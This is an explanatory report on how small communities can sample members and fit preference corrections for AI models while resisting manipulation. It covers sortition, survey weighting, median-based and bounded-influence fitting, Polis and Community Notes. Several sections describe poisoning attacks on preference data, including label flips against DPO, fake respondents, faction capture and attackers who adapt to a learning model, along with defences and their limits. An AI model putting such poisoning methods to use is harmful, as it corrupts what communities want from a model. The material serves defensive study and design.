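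De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) take a different approach in *Maximally Random Sortition*. Their method, MaxEntropy, gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. Organisers can easily explain it as drawing 30 volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again if the panel fails. With many quotas this would take far too long, so they wrote a faster algorithm that produces the same lottery, and it solved 78 of 86 real cases. A forum with one quota could use the simple procedure itself. In the newcomer example, this would take about 17,000 attempts on average, which a computer can easily handle.

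De Azevedo and Gölz also prove that MaxEntropy resists all three kinds of manipulation as well as any rule can, provided a valid panel can come entirely from groups with many volunteers. This guarantee is of little use to a small community. If each of those groups makes up at least a share κ of the pool (plus enough people to fill a panel), their upper limit on any one person's chance of selection is k/(κᵏn) for a panel of k drawn from a pool of n. With 30 seats and κ at a fifth, that limit is far above 100% even if everyone on Earth volunteered. In the patients' forum example, MaxEntropy gives the liar a 55% chance, slightly higher than under Goldilocks.

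For a small forum, the choice of rule therefore matters less than the choice of quotas. Organisers can use the forum's records of when each account joined to check who is a newcomer, but anyone can claim to be a patient. A few quotas based on facts the organisers already hold are safer than many based on self-reported facts.

Organisers can cheat too, by redrawing the panel until they like the result. Some assemblies prevent this by publishing a numbered list of about 1,000 valid panels, with the names removed, and drawing one of the numbers in public.

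### Weighting after the answers are in

Organisers who already have an unbalanced sample can weight it, counting some responses more than others so that each group's influence matches its share of the community. Each response's weight is its group's share of the community divided by that group's share of the sample.

Suppose a group is 20% of the community but gave only two of 40 responses, or 5%. Each of those two gets a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each of the other 38 gets 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. The weighted sample has the right proportions, but two people determine a fifth of the result. If the raw split is 22–18 for blunt answers, weighting lowers support for bluntness from 55% to 46% when both of them prefer gentle answers and raises it to 62% when both prefer blunt ones.

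The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced. Healthcare Economist describes it as the size of an equally weighted sample that would be about as precise:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 40² / (2 × 4² + 38 × 0.84²), or about 27. The organisers have lost the equivalent of 13 respondents, and their sampling error is about a fifth larger.

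A false claim of membership increases a respondent's weight as well as their chance of selection. If one of the other 38 respondents claims to belong to the scarce group, the group appears to have three members, each with a weight of 2.7. The liar's influence more than triples, and the two real members each lose a third of theirs.

### One respondent in a national poll

In 2016 the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran a daily poll on the US presidential election, using a panel of about 3,000 people. One of them was a young black man who supported Donald Trump. Few people like him had joined the panel, so the poll gave his answers as much as 30 times the average weight and 300 times the lowest, according to FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016), which summarises an analysis by Nate Cohn of the New York Times. He could improve Trump's margin by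 a point on his own, and Hillary Clinton once took the lead when he was missing from the sample.

The weights were so large because the pollsters matched the sample to many small categories. In *Weighting the Daybreak Poll* (2016), Meijer lists 12 combinations of sex and age. One of them, men aged 18 to 21, made up just 3.5% of the target population. Many pollsters trim their weights by setting a maximum. Meijer's team decided against it, accepting larger random errors in return for less bias and a more reliable nightly program.

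The pollsters thought critics exaggerated the man's importance. The Los Angeles Times' *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) put his effect at often less than a point, and noted that another heavily weighted young black man supported Clinton. The poll's final figures had Trump winning the popular vote by three points, but he lost it by two, an error too large for one respondent to explain. In Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, the survey's director, Jill Darling, blames an excess of rural respondents, which the weights did not correct for. Adjusting for it would have put Clinton almost two points ahead.

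The poll also shows how respondents' honest mistakes can distort weights. The pollsters weighted people by how they said they had voted in 2012, and some people wrongly remember backing the winner. If some supposed Obama voters had really voted for Mitt Romney, the weighted sample would have leaned Republican. Removing this weight generally shifted the result by one or two points, and in three of the 14 weeks it turned a Trump lead into a Clinton lead. Darling doubted that this weighting was the main problem.

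A weight of 30 in a panel of 3,000 is about 1% of the total. In the sample of 40, each person with a weight of 4 has 10% of the total, so a small community can easily give one respondent ten times the share that made national news. Trimming the weights would reduce that share, but a cap of 2 would leave the scarce group with 11% of the total instead of 20%.

Gelman (2016), in *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*, recommends a model instead. The analyst predicts answers from characteristics such as age and education, so that the estimate for a rare type of respondent also uses answers from similar people, and then averages the predictions, weighting each type by its share of the population. This reduces the influence of a single person without ignoring their group. But as Gelman acknowledges, the model gives the wrong answer if respondents' opinions differ from those of other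 people with the same characteristics. When a faction volunteers, its members' opinions do differ in this way.

### Limiting what each respondent controls

Once the organisers have settled who may answer, the simplest way to limit how much of the sample each person supplies is to cap labels per person. In the earlier open call, organised members judged ten pairs each and the others three, so the organised members were 57% of respondents but supplied 82% of the labels. A cap of three would reduce their share of the labels to 57%, but it would discard 420 of the 735 labels. A cap also restricts members who would label many pairs in good faith, and anyone with several accounts can avoid it unless the organisers check identities.

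Assigning items at random stops people from concentrating their labels on one subject. Suppose the items cover 20 subjects equally and each person judges ten. Someone who can choose may use all ten labels on one subject, such as a particular medicine. With random assignment, the same person would give that medicine half a label on average, so a faction would need about 20 people to give it ten. However, members who know the medicine well can no longer concentrate on it, and many will judge subjects they know nothing about. Organisers also have to count skipped items towards the ten, or an attacker can keep skipping until the right subject appears.

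Giving each item to several people protects questions on which most members agree better than close ones. Suppose three people judge each item and the majority decides. If 90% of honest members prefer one answer, one attacker among the three raises the other answer's chance of winning from 3% to 19%, whereas an attacker judging the item alone would always decide it. If honest members divide 55–45, one attacker among the three raises the minority answer's chance from 43% to 70%. Using three people per item also means that 200 labels cover only about 66 items instead of 200. Fitting the local correction to every label, rather than to the majority answers, preserves information about how closely people divided. One false label then affects the fit as much as it would if it were the only label on its item, but the organisers can see that others disagreed with it.

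A closed recruitment window gives outsiders less time to gather. But a very short one favours groups that can alert their supporters within an hour and excludes people who are ill, travelling or rarely online, which is a serious fault on a health forum. Organisers can avoid much of this by fixing the list of eligible members before announcing anything, then giving those members several weeks to answer. People who join after the list is fixed still have no say until the next round.

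### Communities without a membership list

Random selection needs a sampling frame, which is a list or procedure that gives every member a known chance of being chosen. Even governments sometimes lack one. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) notes that the United Kingdom and the United States have no population register. In Germany, municipalities hold the registers, while French organisers have recruited by dialling random telephone numbers.

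An online forum usually has a list of accounts, which is an imperfect substitute for a list of members. Some people have several accounts, many accounts are abandoned, and people who read without registering do not appear. Sampling only accounts that were active in the months before the announcement excludes abandoned accounts and any created in response to it. It also excludes members who have been away, perhaps because they disliked the forum's tone.

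If many readers have no account, the organisers can sample visits by showing an invitation on, say, one visit in every 100. Someone who visits 30 times in a month then has a 26% chance of seeing at least one invitation, compared with 1% for someone who visits once. If the organisers know how often each person visits, they can correct for this by giving frequent visitors' answers less weight. But a person who understates their visits gives their own answers too much weight, and a program that reloads the page can collect invitations.

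Diasporas are harder to sample, because their members may share neither a website nor an organisation. Random dialling reaches people who belong to no association, but if the diaspora is 1% of the population, finding 30 members takes about 3,000 answered calls even if every member agrees to take part. Drawing names from the lists of several associations, places of worship and language schools is much cheaper. But it leaves out people who belong to none of them, and whoever chooses the institutions has considerable control over the sample.

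Organisers can also ask each participant to invite others, which reaches people who appear on no list. This is the riskiest substitute, because if everyone may invite three people, one faction member can start a chain that reaches 40 people in three rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), enough to fill a whole sample with friends of friends. Starting from many unconnected people and stopping each chain after one or two rounds limits this risk, although the organisers still cannot calculate anyone's chance of selection. An open call followed by a random draw among those who respond does not correct for uneven turnout, so a faction that supplies 57% of the volunteers can expect 57% of the seats.

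## Fitting methods that limit each contributor's influence

Even a carefully selected community sample may include people who exaggerate and a few who lie. Organisers can limit the damage by choosing a fitting method that stops any single contributor from moving the result very far. The simplest change is to replace an average with a median.

### Mean and median

Suppose seven members of the health forum each say how blunt answers should be, from 0 (very gentle) to 100 (very blunt). Their sincere scores are 30, 35, 40, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The mean is 42, and the median, which is the middle score, is 40. If the member whose score is 55 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 49, closer to what that member wants, but the median stays at 40.

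The median depends on how many scores lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. A member whose preferred score is above the median cannot raise it by reporting a higher score, and could only lower it by reporting a score below it. The median is therefore strategyproof as long as each member wants the result to be close to their own preferred score.

Groups can still move the median. Two newcomers who report 100 raise it from 40 to 45, four raise it to 50, and six raise it to 55, the highest sincere score. Eight newcomers outnumber the seven members and raise it to 100.

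Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of a sample that attackers must control to move the result as far as they like. If scores have no upper limit, one person can move the mean anywhere, so its breakdown point is one seventh here and almost zero in a large sample. The median's is about half. No rule can do better unless it has a default answer, because when there are as many attackers as honest people, nobody can tell from the scores which group is which.

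An estimate with a high breakdown point can still shift by a limited amount, and that shift can matter a great deal. If four members want 30 and three want 70, the median is 30, but two more people who report 70 move it to 70. The median also adds no protection for single yes-or-no labels, because nobody can exaggerate them. The median of 40 such labels is the majority answer, so five added labels for the minority answer reverse a 22–18 split.

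### A cap on what one person can change

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, studied the case where each voter scores only a few of many items. Some items may then have no honest scores, so a single attacker can set their median to anything. They therefore required bounded influence, meaning that removing any one voter changes each item's result by at most a fixed amount L. F attackers working together can then change a result by at most F × L.

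Neither the mean nor the median has this property. The quadratically regularised median does. It is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter n's score and the sum runs over everyone who scored the item. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term pulls the result towards zero, and it pulls harder the further away the result gets. Each voter pulls towards their own score with a strength of one, however extreme that score is. When the result lies between two scores, the pulls balance at

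z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z)

Adding one voter therefore moves the result by L at most.

For a community, zero can represent the base preference model. Suppose the organisers estimate a bluntness weight for each member, on the same scale as the local correction, and combine the estimates with this rule. Every honest member who judged a subject wants a weight of 1, and five colluding voters each report −5. Each table cell gives the result without the colluders, then with them.

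| Honest members who judged the subject | L = 0.01 | L = 0.05 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, then −0.05 | 0, then −0.25 | 0, then −5 |
| 2 | 0.02, then −0.03 | 0.10, then −0.15 | 1, then −3 |
| 10 | 0.10, then 0.05 | 0.50, then 0.25 | 1, then 1 |
| 40 | 0.40, then 0.35 | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |

With L = 1, the colluders completely control a subject that nobody else has judged, but with L = 0.05 and a neutral base model, they can only reduce the predicted preference for blunt answers from 50% to 44%.

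The same cap applies to honest members, so n of them can move the result by at most n × L. A limit that makes five attackers harmless therefore also leaves a community of ten with almost no influence. Ten members who agree completely get half of the weight they want when L is 0.05, and a tenth of it when L is 0.01. Even 40 members in full agreement get a weight of only 0.40 at the tightest setting, which corresponds to a 60% preference for blunt answers when they wanted 73%.

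Allouah and colleagues also designed a rule that gives the exact mean once 8Δ/L people have voted, provided all scores lie between −Δ and Δ. With scores between −1 and 1 and L = 0.05, that is 160 voters per item, more than many forums could find. They also conjecture that when voters score only some of the items, no rule with bounded influence can always recover the preference of a majority.

An ordinary local correction already limits each person's influence in this way if the organisers limit what each person can submit. The proof for the regularised median requires only that each voter's pull has a maximum strength and that the penalty sets a minimum curvature. Both conditions hold for penalised logistic regression. If each person gives at most c labels and no feature difference is longer than D, removing one person moves the weights by at most cD/λ, where λ is the shrinkage penalty. With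 one label per person, feature differences of one unit and λ = 10, the limit is 0.1. With ten labels per person it is 1, which is barely a restriction. Lowering the cap on labels therefore tightens the limit as much as raising the penalty by the same factor, without shrinking the weights further.

How the penalty grows with distance also matters when each person has their own model. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied systems that learn a personal model for each user and use a penalty to keep these models close to a shared one. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, a user with a more extreme model pulls harder on the shared one, so a single attacker can move it anywhere. If the penalty grows in proportion to the distance, every user's pull has the same maximum. In a test on handwritten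 digits with ten honest users, a single attacker took over the shared model under the squared penalty but not under the proportional one.

All these limits apply to accounts, so someone who runs 11 fake respondents has 11 times the permitted influence.

### Removing the reward for lying

Exaggeration is harder to prevent when people compare responses that differ in several ways. Suppose one member cares only about bluntness and another only about brevity, and the model must adopt one of two styles. The balanced style scores 0.5 on both qualities, while the harsh style scores 0.75 on bluntness and 0 on brevity. If both members report their values honestly, the balanced style totals 1 and the harsh style 0.75. If the first member pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like bluntness, the balanced style's total falls to 0.5. The harsh style then wins, and the first member loses nothing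 by lying because they do not care about brevity.

That example is adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which proves that two existing methods for learning from diverse people are vulnerable to such lies. With one of them, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, reduce the group's average satisfaction almost to zero when a much better result was possible.

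They also proved that complete protection can greatly reduce average satisfaction. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average, or a twentieth with 20 labellers. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options, neither of which is useful to a community.

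Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small reward for lying, and assume that the model can change each feature of its behaviour independently. It could then become blunter without becoming longer, which the two styles in the example do not allow. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate set of Bradley–Terry weights to each labeller's own labels.
2. Draw a confidence region around each set, containing all the weights that are reasonably consistent with that person's labels.
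3. Choose one set of weights from each person's region and take the median of each feature's weight. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a collection of plausible medians.
4. Judge each possible behaviour of the model by the plausible median that rates it lowest, and pick the behaviour with the best such rating.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration, as it did with the seven scores. The last step is called pessimistic because it avoids behaviour that looks good only under an optimistic interpretation of the data.

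The method comes with two guarantees, each of which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The most that labeller i can gain by misreporting is

c·κᵢ·√((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features, k is the number of labellers and n is the number of labels from each. The coverage number κᵢ is large when labeller i's comparisons provide little evidence about some way the model might behave. The constant c is unspecified.

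The other guarantee limits how far average satisfaction can fall below the best possible level when labellers are truthful:

c·√(d·log(k/δ) / k) + c·k·κ*·√((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* measures only how well comparisons cover the best behaviour, for the labeller whose comparisons cover it worst. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from uncertainty about each person's weights, and it grows with the number of people unless each person also gives many more labels.

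To see how large these limits are in a small sample, suppose bluntness is the only feature, every constant and coverage number is 1, and δ is 0.05. If weights and features both run from −1 to 1, the largest possible gain or loss is 2.

| Labellers | Labels from each | Limit on the gain from lying | Limit on the community's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.84 | 17.3 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.26 | 5.8 |
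| 20 | 1,000 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.96 | 193 |

With 20 people and ten labels each, a liar might still gain 42% of the maximum. The limit on the community's loss is above 2 in every row, so it rules out no possible loss. Lowering the limit's second term to 0.1 would take about 280,000 labels from each of the 20 people. These are worst-case limits with invented constants. The method may do much better in practice, but a small community cannot rely on the proof.

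Extra features loosen the limits further. Ten labels cannot cover 20 independent features, so there is no evidence about some behaviour, and the coverage number and both limits become infinite. The method can add a shrinkage term to keep them finite, but the limits remain very loose.

Strategyproofness removes an individual's reason to lie, but it doesn't prevent capture by a faction whose members answer sincerely and supply most of the sample. It also doesn't stop someone from controlling the median with enough fake respondents.

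### When an attacker reverses a limited number of labels

Another approach is to assume that some labels are false and try to limit the harm they do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), who also calculated how many labels an attacker must reverse to reach a chosen result, designed such a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It builds on their earlier finding that, when scores are weighted sums of fixed features, reversing a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount whose size depends only on how much the two responses differ. The organisers can therefore calculate the size of the shift for every label in advance, without knowing which labels are false.

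Their simplest method, trimming, removes the K labels whose reversal would have the largest effect and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these labels but gives them less weight. Neither method is designed to identify the false labels.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker only reverses existing labels, that there are at most K reversals, and that training stays within a limited distance of its starting point. The gradient then differs from the one that clean data would give by at most

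(error caused by trimming honest data) + K·s / (N − K)

where N is the number of labels and s is the largest shift that any remaining label could cause. Yang and colleagues convert this into a limit on how far the model's behaviour can change, which holds however long training lasts. If the attacker reverses more than K labels, the guarantee no longer applies.

Trimming works best when a few labels matter far more than the others, such as the label on a pair of answers that differ by four units of bluntness when the other pairs differ by one. If all the comparisons are alike, trimming can do harm. Suppose 20 of 200 labels are false and every pair differs by one unit. The method has no basis for choosing which 20 to remove. If it removes only honest labels, false labels rise from 10% of the data to 11%.

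Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons drawn from Reddit and reversed 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model's choices among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained on clean data. The penalty in the table shrinks the fitted model towards the starting model.

| Method | No attack | Random reversals | Reversal of the labels with most effect | Reversals aimed at a chosen result |
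|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Trimming alone almost eliminated the damage when the attacker reversed exactly the labels that trimming removes. Against the attack aimed at a chosen result, trimming did worse than no defence because it caught only 42% of the false labels and discarded many honest ones. The penalty helped a good deal against that attack, but with no attack, it changed the model more than randomly reversing 30% of the labels changed an undefended model.

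A defence can fail badly against a threat it was not designed for. In the test against random reversals, a method that corrects for random mistakes had the best result, with a distance of 0.010 from the clean model. Against the targeted attack, its distance was 1.08, almost four times the distance with no defence.

The effect of being too cautious is easier to measure. When nobody attacked but the organisers prepared for 30% false labels, trimming changed the model's behaviour by 0.018 and soft trimming changed it by 0.007. These figures do not show how much the defences reduced accuracy or quality.

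Weak attacks may not be worth defending against in this way. In smaller tests with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, every method with a penalty ended up further from the clean model than no defence did when the attacker reversed 5% of the labels. On the Reddit data, the distance was about twice as large. The penalised methods were clearly better than no defence once the attacker reversed 20%. A community that expects only a few false labels could therefore be worse off with the defence than without it, although a determined attacker might well reach 20% in a sample of 200.

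### When the attacker can watch the model learn

Some organisers update a model continuously as new feedback arrives, so an attacker can observe the effect of each false label before choosing the next. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate certified bounds, or proven upper limits, on the harm any such attacker could do.

They assume that each new piece of data is poisoned with a fixed probability, and that the attacker must keep it within a permitted range. Otherwise the attacker can see everything and follow any strategy. Let θ be the model's current weights, z the attacker's next data point, and V any function of the weights. The long-run average harm is then no more than the largest possible value, over all θ and z, of

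harm at θ + (expected V after the next update − V at θ)

Once the system has settled down, the average change in V is zero, so adding that change to the harm does not alter the average harm. An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the largest value of this sum is a limit on the average harm. Any choice of V gives a valid limit, and a computer can search for the choice that gives the lowest one.

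So far, Bose and colleagues can do this search efficiently only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which sort items into two classes using a weighted sum of features. In their tests on classifiers with 1–5% poisoned data, every attack they tried did less harm than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model with 30 features, trained on ratings of how helpful and correct responses were. This model is close in form to a local correction.

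Protection again reduces accuracy. The method selects its settings by minimising the ordinary error plus a multiple of the certified harm, so the organisers have to decide how much accuracy to give up. For classifiers, one of these settings is the strength of the shrinkage penalty, which reduces the influence of honest data as well as the attacker's, as it does in a local correction.

A fixed probability of poisoning is a reasonable assumption for a large service, where attackers are a small and stable part of the traffic. It is less reasonable for a small forum, where one person can decide to submit half of next week's labels. The bound also describes the long run, whereas a community may fit its correction only once. But fitting once gives an attacker no intermediate results to adapt to.

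### When most of the sample may be false

None of these methods helps much if attackers supply more than half of the data. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that something can still be learned in that case.

If only a quarter of the labels are honest, attackers could use the rest to imitate three other communities, each as large and as consistent as the real one. No method could then identify the real community from the labels alone. But a method can still produce a short list of candidate models, at least one of which is close to the model the honest data would give. As the honest share falls, the list has to get longer and the guarantee gets weaker.

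A small set of trusted labels can then identify the right candidate. The organisers might collect these in person from members they have known for years. If one candidate predicts that members will choose blunt answers 70% of the time and another predicts 30%, the majority of 15 trusted labels will identify the right one 95% of the time. Telling 55% from 45% with the same confidence takes about 270 labels.

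The trusted labels are used only to choose between existing corrections. They could not replace the larger sample, because 15 judgments are far too few to fit a correction with 20 features. The approach is therefore attractive for a forum that can vouch for a few members but not for most respondents. However, the theory assumes far more untrusted data than a small forum usually has. The trusted set can also be captured, since a faction that supplies eight of the 15 labels can choose the correction it likes best.

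### Why disagreement protects attackers

The theory also assumes that the honest data has something in common. When honest people disagree widely, false labels are much harder to exclude, and Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully overcome this difficulty.

They consider N contributors, of whom F are attackers. The goal is a model close to the average of the honest contributors' preferred models. Since some error is unavoidable, they ask for a guarantee of the form

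error ≤ C × (largest difference between any two honest contributors)

No algorithm can give such a guarantee if F is at least half of N. If F is smaller, C cannot be less than F/(N − F). Collecting more labels from each honest person does not change these limits.

The reason becomes clear from a single set of answers. Suppose 100 people respond, 90 of whom want a bluntness weight of 0 and ten of whom want a weight of 1. The organisers know that ten of the respondents are fake, but not which ten. There are at least two possible explanations:

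- The ten who want bluntness are the fakes. All the honest members want 0, so the correct answer is 0.
- The ten who want bluntness are real, and ten of the others are fakes. Of the 90 honest members, ten want 1 and 80 want 0, so the correct answer is 10/90, or about 0.11.

The answers are identical in both cases, so any algorithm must give the same result in both. In the first case the honest contributors all agree, so the guarantee requires a result of 0. In the second case that result is wrong by 0.11, the value of F/(N − F) in the theorem.

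The unavoidable error grows with the range of honest opinion. If members' preferred weights run from −1 to 1, ten attackers among 100 contributors can cause an error of 0.22, or about five percentage points when opinion is close to an even split. If members' weights all lie within 0.1 of one another, the unavoidable error falls to 0.011. With the wider range and 30 attackers, it rises to 0.86.

The theorem's proof shows that false data can do as much harm as direct tampering with the updates that users' devices send during training. Other researchers had already proved similar limits for such tampering. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that every attack will succeed, but it does mean that no improvement in fitting methods will let a divided community reliably exclude false labels using the labels alone.

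### How filters remove real minorities

Many defences look for unusual labels and discard them. A typical filter works in four steps:

1. Fit a model to all the labels.
2. Calculate how surprising each label is under that model.
3. Remove the most surprising ones.
4. Fit the model again.

Suppose 100 honest members judge one pair each, and 85 choose the gentle answer while 15 choose the blunt one. The fitted model gives the blunt answer a 15% chance of being preferred, so each label for bluntness has a residual of 0.85 and each label for gentleness has a residual of 0.15. If the filter removes the ten labels with the largest residuals, all ten come from the minority, and support for bluntness falls from 15% to 6%. Removing another tenth eliminates the minority, and the new model predicts that the whole forum prefers gentle answers.

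Nobody lied in this example. The filter measured disagreement with the majority, which may come from false labels or from minority opinions. It would also miss many real attacks. If someone had added 20 fake labels for gentle answers, the filter would have kept them because they looked ordinary, and removed honest members who disagreed.

A correction with many features makes the problem worse for small groups within the community. Suppose only four members take a particular medicine, and they want detailed warnings that everyone else finds alarming. Their labels disagree with the general pattern, and few similar labels support them. An attacker's labels about that medicine would look the same. Filtering out people instead of individual labels would also discard these four members' judgments on every other subject.

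Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that in fields without a clear right answer, such as content moderation, rejecting outliers means rejecting the views of minorities, which they consider unethical. They also point out that an attacker can always claim to hold an unusual opinion sincerely. The organisers cannot disprove this claim from the labels, so they need other evidence, such as when the accounts were created or how the respondents were recruited.

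The median has a milder form of the same fault. It removes nobody, but when every member gives a single yes-or-no answer, it produces the same result for an 85–15 split as for a 55–45 one. Ordinary logistic regression would preserve the difference, predicting a 15% preference for bluntness in one case and 45% in the other. A community that uses the median to resist exaggeration therefore loses some of its ability to represent outnumbered members.

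## Requiring agreement across groups

A bridging rule, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, protects outnumbered members better than a raw majority vote. Under this rule, a statement such as "answers should be blunt" counts as a norm of the health forum only if members on different sides support it. A faction can win a majority vote by bringing in more people from its own side, but they add almost nothing under a bridging rule.

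Two widely used systems apply this idea. Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, sorts participants into groups and looks for statements that every group supports. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), places contributors on a spectrum of opinion and publishes corrections that appeal to both ends. Neither system was designed to fit preference models. However, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), Anthropic used Polis with about a thousand US adults to draft a foundational document for language models.

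### Polis and the product of group agreement

In a Polis consultation, participants see short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. The program puts people with similar voting records into the same group and then scores each statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the score as a product with one term for each group:

(1 + number in the group who agree) / (2 + number in the group who voted)

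Each term estimates the group's agreement rate. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and they matter less as votes accumulate. On its page *Group Informed Consensus*, the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, uses that name for the score.

The product does protect a community against a captured sample. In the earlier open call, an organised group supplied 60 of the 105 respondents. If all 60 support blunt answers and nine of the other 45 do, overall support is 66%, but the product is only 0.21. If the group brings another 60 supporters, overall support rises to 78%, but the product stays at 0.21. A statement supported by two thirds of each group would have a product of 0.44.

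### How a small faction gains a veto

The same arithmetic means that when 40 members vote, ten who form their own group can keep any statement they dislike near the bottom of the ranking. Suppose 80% of the other 30 members and 10% of the ten agree with a statement in favour of blunt answers. The statement has the support of 25 of the 40 members, or 62.5%, but the product of the two groups' rates is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or 0.13 with the added 1 and 2. A statement with 60% support in both groups has one supporter fewer, yet its product is 0.36.

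This is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project says that even one small group, if united, should be able to stop a statement from scoring well, because otherwise a couple of large groups could always get their way. This aim is reasonable for a consultation, where a low-scoring statement is only left out of the points of common ground.

It works less well for preference labels. In the same example, the blunt answer's product is 0.08, while the gentle answer's is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If organisers recorded whichever answer had the higher product, the gentle answer would win with 15 supporters out of 40. With two groups, the more united one decides the result, almost regardless of its size. Even with the added 1 and 2, three members who all choose the gentle answer would outweigh a group of 30 that prefers the blunt one by 24 to 6, provided the program put those three in their own group.

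### Why groups found in a few dozen people are unstable

The result then depends on how the program forms the groups. Polis starts with a table of everyone's votes. Most people have not seen every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement (Grossi 2026, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*). It then compresses the table into a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters. It picks the number of clusters with the highest silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own cluster than to the next one.

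The choice of clusters can greatly change a statement's score. The table shows the same 40 votes, 25 of them in favour, under three possible groupings.

| Grouping | Members who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 and the faction of ten | 24 of 30, 1 of 10 | 0.13 |
| The 30 divided in half, and the faction | 12 of 15, 12 of 15, 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Two groups of 20, each with half the faction | 13 of 20, 12 of 20 | 0.38 |

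Small samples make such differences likely. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis works poorly with small numbers and needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements. In *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2020) created artificial data with known groups and checked whether standard methods could find them. They counted a result as a success when the silhouette coefficient reached 0.5, a common threshold. These are the success rates for 40 people with k-means, the clustering method that Polis uses. The separation is the distance between the groups' centres, in standard deviations.

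| True groups | Separation of 3 | Separation of 4 | Separation of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| A tenth and nine tenths | 21% | 53% | 98% |

A separation of 3 is quite wide, since only about 7% of each group would be nearer to the other group's centre. Collecting more people did not help at that distance, and with 160 people the success rate fell to 22% for equal groups and 3% for unequal ones. Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 people for each expected group, and using the method only when the groups are likely to be far apart. A faction of ten is smaller than they recommend, even if its opinions are distinctive.

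A forum may also have no real factions. Polis always creates at least two groups, so it would split the members anyway and give each side a veto. Dalmaijer and colleagues found that the silhouette coefficient never reached 0.5 in 100 artificial samples without groups. Organisers could therefore apply that threshold themselves and avoid a bridging rule when their sample falls below it. However, the artificial data was complete, unlike real voting data, which has many missing votes.

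Larger consultations have the same difficulty. Gelauff collected 119 Polis consultations with a median of 332 participants and recalculated the number of groups in 112 of them from the final votes. The number changed in 42, usually upwards. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes as well as their content. Gelauff does not regard the recalculated numbers as more correct, but also could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. Members who lost because of another group's veto could not check whether that group was real.

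Early voters have some control over the agenda too. Polis shows some statements more often than others, and its formula favours those that people have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposed, if the two are otherwise alike. A faction that arrives first could therefore keep a statement away from many later participants. (A software fault switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

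### How Community Notes measures support across viewpoints

Community Notes does without clusters. Contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system models the rating that user u gives to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, and the rater's intercept i_u measures how generous that person's ratings usually are. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a spectrum of viewpoints, which in practice often matches political orientation. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept i_n measures the support left after the model accounts for the average, the rater's generosity and shared viewpoints. X normally shows a note to the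 public only if i_n is above 0.40.

The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for intercepts (0.15) as for viewpoint factors (0.03), so the fit attributes support to shared viewpoints whenever possible.

The calculation for a single note resembles drawing a line through points on a graph. Each point is one rater, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The slope is f_n, and i_n is the line's height at the neutral viewpoint after subtracting the mean and the raters' usual generosity. The line is steep but fairly low in the middle if only one side likes the note, and flat and high if both do.

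In the next table, 100 people rate a note. Camp A has a viewpoint of 0.5 and camp B has −0.5. The mean plus the rater's intercept is 0.3.

| Ratings | Share who say "helpful" | Note intercept | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from A and 50 from B, all helpful | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 90 from A and 10 from B, all helpful | 100% | 0.52 | Yes |
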